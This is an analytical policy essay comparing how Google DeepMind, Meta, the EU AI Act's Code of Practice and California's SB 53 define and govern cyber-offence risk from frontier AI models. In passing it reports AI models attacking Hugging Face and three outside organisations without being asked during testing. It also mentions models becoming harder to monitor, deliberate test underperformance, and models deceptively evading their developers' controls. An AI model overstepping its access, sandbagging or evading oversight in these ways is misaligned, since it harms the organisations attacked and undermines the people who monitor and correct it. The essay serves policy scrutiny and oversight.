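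Anthropic's original reasons for not having a cyber threshold have weakened. In 2025 it did not know what safeguards to require, but it now has a working set in Fable. The worry that fixed rules would be too rigid also applies less to version 3 of the policy, which calls for a strong argument that a risk is under control instead of a specific list of measures. Anthropic could add cyber on the same terms. Before releasing a model that could find and exploit zero-days by itself, it would then have to explain why the release was safe and who should have access, but it could still choose the safeguards.

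## Google DeepMind and Meta: thresholds defined by the harm expected

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold in its voluntary framework. The threshold describes how much harm a model could add, whereas OpenAI's describes attacks a model could carry out. Meta also started from harm in its first framework, listing disasters and assessing whether a model would make one possible. Lists of technical feats go out of date as attacks and defences change. Thresholds based on harm mostly avoid this problem, but they are harder for outsiders to check because they depend on the company's own estimates.

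### Google's single cyber level

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. The company's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) still called it the latest version in August. Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and has one for cyber. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

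Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $100 billion, and a model raises the chance of one from 1% to 2% a year. The model adds $1 billion of expected harm a year, even if the attack never happens. A thousand extra extortion cases a year, costing $1 million each, would add the same amount. Google's definition fits the power grid attack better than the extortion cases because it refers to high-impact attacks. But the framework does not specify how large an attack has to be, or how much expected harm counts as severe.

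Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if rival models already offer the same help. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has a similar effect. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for CBRN weapons and misalignment but not for cyber, so a model that helped criminals rob hundreds of medium-sized companies might not reach any formal level.

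### What outsiders can check

An outside tester can check whether a model produces a working zero-day exploit against hardened software, but nobody can test expected harm in this way. Expected harm depends on how many people would use the model for attacks, what has held them back so far and how quickly defenders would respond. Two teams could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model had reached Google's level. With an exploit test, people may still argue about what "hardened" means, as they do about OpenAI's Critical threshold, but they can look at the same result.

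Google's definition covers dangers that a list of feats can miss. For example, a model that greatly helped elite hackers but still needed occasional hints could easily reach Google's level, even if it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The definition also adapts to better defences. The Frontier Model Forum considers clear cyber thresholds inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep emerging while others are patched. If software makers used AI to remove most serious flaws, a model with today's skills would add less harm, and Google could apply looser rules without rewriting the definition.

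A company could also abuse that flexibility. It could conclude that a more capable model is no more dangerous than the last one because defences have improved, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had evidence for this or had assumed it for convenience.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes part of Google's method. Google studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It went through each attack with one or two experts, who estimated what each of seven stages had cost the attacker. Google then estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. For example, if an attack cost $1 million, including $600,000 to develop the exploit, a model that halved the cost of developing the exploit would make the whole attack 30% cheaper.

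Costs are easier to estimate than harm, but Google still has to estimate how much harm a given saving would cause. A 30% saving could lead to many more attacks if lack of money was holding attackers back, but it might lead to hardly any more if they feared retaliation or had no way to profit. The cost estimates are also rough, since they come from very few experts and from past attacks, which may not resemble the ones that AI makes possible.

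### How the cyber level changed

Google's earlier thresholds were closer to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had two cyber levels, one for automating simple attacks and one for helping amateurs with severe ones. Version 2.0 (2025) redefined both in terms of cost, and Version 3.0 (2025) replaced them with the present level.

| Version | What a model had to do to reach a cyber level |
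|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, or enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations, or cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
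| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with stronger recommended security for the model weights |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance. That is a reasonable aim for a framework about extreme risks. But outsiders could at least dispute the tenfold reduction in version 2.0, and version 3.0 has no similar number.

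The change also removed the level that covered attacks on weak targets. Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly secured company networks from start to finish, so it might well have met Google's 2024 definition. It would meet the current one only if Google also expected such attacks to cause severe harm.

Redefining a threshold can also remove a warning. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not, under a revised framework it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The revised framework may well be more accurate, but the two findings are hard to compare because Google changed both the model and the method. The cyber alert remained in place.

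### From early warning to approval

Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It runs "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and computing power to bring out abilities that a determined attacker might find. Google uses the results, along with expert judgment and other evidence, to determine whether the model has reached an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level. This margin is meant to keep a model from reaching the critical level unnoticed between two assessments.

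When that happens, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it says it will record that uncertainty and choose safeguards accordingly.

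For a model at the critical level, Google develops safeguards such as refusal training, account monitoring and user verification, and tests whether attackers can get around them. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model externally. If Google later makes material changes to the safety case, for example after an incident, the body reviews it again.

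A small private release, for instance to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without the full assessment if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google repeats the assessment if a new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, rather than for every update. In 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

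Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve response plans. Version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers it an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the limited external accountability. The criticism is fair. OpenAI also makes its decisions internally, but its framework says who recommends a release, who decides and who can reverse the decision. Google says only that it "aims" to inform the relevant governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

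### The exemption for internal use

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for releasing a model externally, not for using it inside the company or developing it further. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. It separately requires security for the model's weights, including during development.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary misuse, since most people who would use a model to commit crimes do not work at Google. It makes less sense for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models attacked a real company during an internal evaluation. Google does have rules for risky internal uses, but they apply only once a model reaches a level for misalignment or automated AI research, so reaching the cyber level alone does not trigger them.

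Google has also become less explicit about pausing. In version 1.0, it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model was close to a critical level and the safeguards were not ready. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence, but they still require adequate security for the weights before Google develops a model that has reached the cyber level, so a pause could follow from that.

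### What Google found in its Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model that Google reported as reaching the cyber alert threshold. Google was then still testing for the two critical levels in version 2.0 of its framework, autonomy and uplift. The alert was for uplift, and Google concluded that the model had reached neither critical level. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Google tested for autonomy mainly with capture-the-flag challenges ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty. For uplift, it used eight challenges that covered reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden.

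Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original benchmark of key attack skills. On a newer version with 13 challenges, it completed none from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level.

The score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out difficult attacks alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, the help a model gives attackers, which is what Google's definition concerns. A model that completed nine-tenths of every challenge would also score zero, and a skilled attacker might be able to do the rest.

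Google reached the same conclusion about two later models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro met the alert threshold in February 2026 without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the same result in August. Its model card gives the cyber finding without test scores, although Google promised a fuller report.

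The alert had therefore been on for about a year. This is surprising because Google describes the alert threshold as only "marginally" earlier than the critical level, and AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. The gap between the two thresholds may be larger than Google's description suggests, or the skills measured by such tests may not have been what limited high-impact attacks. Google's findings are too short for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

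Google gave cyber defenders first access to its next generation of models, as reported in September for Gemini 4 Argon (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*) and in October for Gemini 4 Carbon (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a vetted-access programme called Fairwind and has separate chapters on the model's cyber abilities and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. It also covers independent cyber testing and, for CBRN risks, whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

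Google also applies safeguards to models below the critical level, so giving defenders a head start does not show that a model has reached it. On November 23, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed Argon but not Carbon. The exception for small private releases might explain why Carbon had no card, and the missing card is not evidence that Google skipped the assessment.

### Counting rivals' weaker safeguards

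When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it can consider which models are already publicly available and how well their developers protect them. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing Google's model "is likely low", according to the framework. Other factors include how well Google's own safeguards work and how widely it plans to release the model.

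The argument for the clause is the usual marginal-risk argument that strict safeguards on Gemini would mostly burden legitimate security researchers if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Google also says that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

The worry is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, and criminals use them for 100 successful attacks a year. If one company strengthens its safeguards, most of its criminal users switch to the other model, and attacks fall only to 95 a year. If both companies strengthen their safeguards, attacks fall to 10. Each company can truthfully say that its own weak safeguards add only five attacks a year, even though the two companies could prevent 90 by acting together.

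Models are also not perfect substitutes. Some attackers will not bother to switch, and the developer with weaker safeguards may later fix them or withdraw its model. A company that had used that model to justify its own release would then have to reconsider the release, which is difficult once customers depend on the product.

Google's clause has fewer checks than its competitors' versions. OpenAI must announce such a change and stay more protective than the rival, and Anthropic must publish its comparison. Google's framework requires neither an announcement nor a minimum standard, although its governance body must still find the total remaining risk acceptable.

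The rule on protecting model weights has also become looser. In version 2.0, Google could lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it can do so if comparable public models have weaker security, whether or not those models have contributed to such risks.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

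Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reports that Meta's documents for Muse Spark, a 2026 model, belong to a newer generation that states thresholds, test results and release decisions much more explicitly. The 2025 framework therefore shows how Meta approached the problem then, but the limits it applies now may differ.

That framework listed three catastrophic cyber outcomes. The first was a takeover, automated from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. The second was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. The third was widespread economic damage from scams in which the scammer slowly gains a victim's trust. Such fraud exploits people more than software, and OpenAI's and Google's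 cyber thresholds do not mention it.

For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that could lead to it. Meta would rate a model's risk as critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a complete scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned form of release. It would then stop development. If the model gave significant uplift but did not enable a complete scenario, Meta would rate the risk as high and would not release the model. It could release a model with moderate risk.

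Requiring a complete scenario prevents a company from overreacting to one impressive test result. A model that writes excellent exploits would not complete a scenario if attackers still could not move through the victim's network. But if moving through the network is the only step attackers cannot manage, a model that can do only that would complete the scenario. The rating therefore depends heavily on what Meta assumes attackers can already do.

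Because Meta's framework limits critical risk to models that would "uniquely" enable an attack, Meta could argue that its model does not pose a critical risk if a rival's model already enables the same attack. Under Google's framework, a rival's model can make Google's easier to approve, but cannot keep it below the critical level.

Meta could publish the weights of a model it rated as moderate risk. It argued that open release has benefits, including letting outsiders examine a model and find its problems. But the rating depended partly on how Meta planned to release the model, so the same model could be acceptable as an online service and too dangerous to offer as a download.

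## The European Union: cyber offence as a systemic risk

Google and Meta decided for themselves whether to treat hacking as a danger and how to define it. In the European Union, however, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice under the Act lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Each company still decides how much of that risk is acceptable.

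### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

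A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit.

A large model with almost no hacking ability therefore falls into the class, while a smaller one specialised for finding vulnerabilities may not. The European Commission can partly close this gap by designating models, because it considers that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models with systemic risk also face the additional obligations.

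The limit will also become less selective as companies use more computing power. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the limit within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the limit or add tests based on capability.

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for companies that provide these models, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not explain how much testing or security is enough. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in these details.

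### What counts as cyber offence

The Code's definition of cyber offence covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact attackers can achieve. The Code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and the scaling of attacks. The definition is quoted here from *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the relevant part of the Code.

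The definition covers advice, because a model that teaches a novice to attack a power company lowers a barrier even if the novice does all the work. It covers automation, which appears in the examples. The part about greater impact also covers expert groups, which most company thresholds leave out. Unlike Anthropic's old cyber entry, the definition does not require an attack to be destructive, so it can include espionage.

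Autonomous attacks are harder to classify. If a criminal starts an agent that then chooses and attacks its own targets, the model has still enabled the criminal. But a model that attacks without being asked, as happened at Hugging Face, has not helped a malicious person. Such an attack fits better under loss of control, another of the Code's four risks, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A signatory has to assess both risks, so it cannot ignore an attack just because it fits one of them badly.

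The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" are also somewhat ambiguous. If a model helps criminals extort money from 10,000 small companies by simple methods, the attacks are large-scale but hardly sophisticated. Under the Code, companies should resolve such doubts in good faith by considering the probability and severity of harm. That is a good reason to include this case if the total damage would be high.

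The definition identifies a subject that companies have to investigate and does not set a capability threshold. A signatory must examine cyber offence for any model in the systemic-risk class, even one that fails every hacking test. The signatory must then write its own thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers.

### One model from scenario to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds zero-days in common server software and writes working exploits for most of them. The company has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in the EU.

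A company that follows the Code first needs a safety framework. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy. The framework has to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and outline in advance the safeguards that each tier would require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, had no standard for Critical models when Astra approached that level.

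The company then develops risk scenarios. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in the remote-access software of several water companies and shut down their pumps. The Code does not set a minimum number of scenarios or a required level of detail.

The scenarios determine how thoroughly the company must test the model. Its testers must be at least as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the criminals could afford to run 50 agents for a week, testing one agent for an hour would not be enough. The testers also need enough time and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed benchmark can miss abilities its designers did not anticipate.

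The company also has to show that its results apply outside the test, for example by recording how the test environment differs from reality. One obvious difference would be the lack of a security team in a simulated network such as AISI's Zero Energy range. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers, such as a 1–2% chance of €5 billion in damage, or with a word such as "moderate".

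For cyber offence, the company must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may add estimates of harm but cannot rely on them alone. Google's voluntary threshold depends on expected harm, so it would probably need a more concrete description of abilities to qualify. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's framework for regulators repeats the Critical threshold, which Astra has reached, so OpenAI appears to need a higher one.

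The imagined company might place a model in its second tier if it can reliably exploit new flaws in server software, and in its third if it can also take over a defended network without human help. If the model reaches the second tier, the company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and include a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability, the model improves later or attackers get around the safeguards.

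If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not develop, release or use the model until it has added protections and repeated the assessment. This is stricter than Google's framework, which requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases.

Under the Code, companies choose their own safeguards. Its examples include filters, refusal training, access for vetted users only, and keeping the weights private at first. The safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training, given how the company plans to distribute the model. Refusals that an attacker can remove with further training might be adequate as one layer of protection for an online service, but not for a model that anyone can download.

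The company must also protect the weights from theft by insiders and outside criminals. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. Measures include encrypting the weights, registering every copy, screening staff and isolating the model so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere.

This description of the attackers may be out of date, because AI has made hacking much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost only $168, so €1 million would buy thousands of attempts. The Code partly allows for this by requiring companies to consider the current and expected capabilities of their models. It does not explicitly require protection against states, but a company that expects state attackers must include them among those it plans to protect against.

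A company does not have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from such a model, so the exemption is reasonable for ordinary products. But as open-weight models become better at hacking, the exemption will cover increasingly dangerous models.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The company can also proceed without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give suitable outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Signatories have promised to provide such access, whereas AISI depends on developers' goodwill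 for it. Signatories still choose the evaluators, though.

By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning.

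The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can release the model on the day it submits the report. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

### Deadlines after an incident

A signatory must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

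| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

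If criminals used the imagined model to cause lasting damage to a water company's pumps, the model's provider would have two days to report the incident. If they only copied customer records in a serious breach, the provider would have five days. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. But victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used, so a company with poor monitoring might learn of an attack months later or never. The deadlines are therefore most useful for incidents that the company notices itself.

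### Who signed the Code

GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, notes that Anthropic is among the signatories. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers cyber offence.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta. Under Article 55, a company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could offer its own framework, but would have to show that it fulfils the same legal duties.

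CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. However, according to the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

The Code may nevertheless become the standard for all providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

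### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

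An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler explains that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

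The first serious test concerns attacks that no user requested. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

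In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development, and the Code requires companies to manage risk throughout that period. The Commission could therefore argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. This argument is stronger if the model was already on the market during the test. The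 exemption is a serious obstacle for an unreleased model, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. If he is right, OpenAI may have missed the five-day deadline, published the post before its report was due, or concluded that it had no duty to report an internal test. A formal investigation could establish which.

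### Access to Mythos and Astra

The Commission began discussing the systemic risks of Mythos with Anthropic before the model was released and before the Commission had enforcement powers. The headline of Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model* calls this a formal inquiry, but the article describes only discussions. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* argues that the AI Office has legal ways to oversee such a model before it reaches the EU market.

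ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, and began testing it. ENISA had already received GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This access helps the EU understand what the models can do, but ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have announced an AI Office evaluation of either model.

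The EU obtained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, although by September the Commission had the power to demand access to models covered by the Act. Negotiating may have been faster than a legal dispute over a model that Anthropic had released to only a few organisations. But access on Anthropic's terms does not establish what the Commission can require next time.

The Code generally treats different versions of a model as one model, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, its risk assessment should therefore also cover the dangers of Mythos 5, a restricted release with the same weights, even if no European customer can buy it.

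### Whether companies can set their own limits

The imagined company chose its scenarios, defined its tiers and decided what risk was acceptable, so it could in principle set the limit just above whatever its model can do. In November, The Future Society and other organisations made the related criticism, in an open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk explains that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

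The criticism is largely correct about the level of risk. The Code does not set a maximum probability of an attack or a maximum amount of damage, so one company could accept a 1% annual chance of a €10 billion attack, while another accepted only 0.01%. The expected damage would be €100 million a year for the first company and €1 million for the second. There is some reason to omit such limits, since nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably, but without them companies may expose the public to very different risks.

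Companies have much less freedom over the process. A signatory cannot leave cyber out of its framework, as Anthropic did in its scaling policy. It must explain any change to the framework in a record that the AI Office can read, whether published or confidential. It also cannot easily avoid outside testing by pointing to a rival's weak safeguards. To claim that its model is no riskier than a rival's, it needs detailed knowledge of the rival's model, which must also have completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published.

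The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories, so it can also compare the limits that companies propose for themselves. If five companies would withhold a model that can take over a defended network and a sixth would sell it, the AI Office can ask the sixth to justify the difference. If the answer is inadequate, the Commission can reject the company's limit and order changes.

There is little evidence so far of how strictly the Commission will use that power, and it may not have enough staff to use it well. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A small team can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but checking the tests behind that reasoning takes much more work.

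## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI safety, treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes AI help to human hackers, which the EU's Code counts as part of the risk of cyber offence, and so excludes most of the misuse that companies have reported so far. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027.

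### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

These developers must manage "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

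- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- engaging in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A person who hacks with a model's help therefore falls outside the cyber clause, however much the model helped. The law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers from malicious use and malfunctions, which suggests that legislators were also worried about criminals. But findings explain a law's purpose and cannot easily add conduct to a specific list. The clause still covers some malicious use, such as when a criminal starts an agent and leaves it to attack on its own.

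The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. This keeps the baseline for judging marginal risk from rising as other models improve, but it makes little difference to how the law treats hacking, because the cyber clause already leaves out advice.

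### One ransomware attack, with and without a human hacker

Suppose a gang causes $1.5 billion in losses by encrypting a large company's files and demanding a ransom. In one version, the gang asks a model which flaws to exploit, how to reach the central servers and how to write the malware, then carries out the attack itself. In the other, the gang tells an agent to make money from ransomware and leaves it alone. The agent chooses the victim, breaks in, encrypts the files and negotiates the ransom.

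The definition does not cover the human gang's attack. Ransomware is also extortion, but the extortion wording has the same condition about human oversight. If the gang had jailbroken the model to get the advice, the state might argue that the model had evaded its developer's control. That argument is weak, because the user got around the controls and the model did what the user wanted.

The agent's attack appears to be covered. The gang gave the first instruction, but if that counted as meaningful human intervention, the clause would hardly ever apply to criminals. The answer is less clear if a gang member watches the agent and approves each ransom demand. The law refers to "human" oversight but doesn't say that the human must work for the developer or want to prevent harm. On a literal reading, close supervision by a criminal would take the attack out of the definition. A court might avoid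 this odd result by deciding that only oversight meant to prevent harm is meaningful.

Many real cases fall between the two versions. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, people made the critical decisions, which probably counts as meaningful supervision. If so, an equally automated attack would fall outside the definition even if it caused $10 billion in damage.

The size of the loss could also be disputed. Suppose the $1.5 billion consists of a $300 million ransom, $400 million to replace damaged data and machines, and $800 million in lost business. The first two amounts fit the law's wording fairly well, since it counts intangible property, but they total only $700 million. The attack therefore reaches $1 billion only if lost business counts as loss of property. The state could argue that it does, because the law expressly excludes a fall in share value but not other financial losses.

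If the agent instead took $5 million from each of 300 companies, the state would also have to show that this was a single incident. That would be easier if the agent had reached all of them through one software supplier than if it had attacked them one by one.

### What California requires of developers

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law does not set the thresholds, require a regulator's approval or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

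The developer must also comply with its own framework, so its promises become legal duties. It is uncertain how far this applies to promises about models that help human hackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a tier for models that give material technical help with known attacks. But SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that promises about other risks are not legally part of its framework. The state could reply that the company must follow the whole document it published.

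A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

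Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
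- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of the weights of a model like Claude Mythos if nobody was hurt and no catastrophic harm followed. The EU's Code does require signatories to report such a theft.

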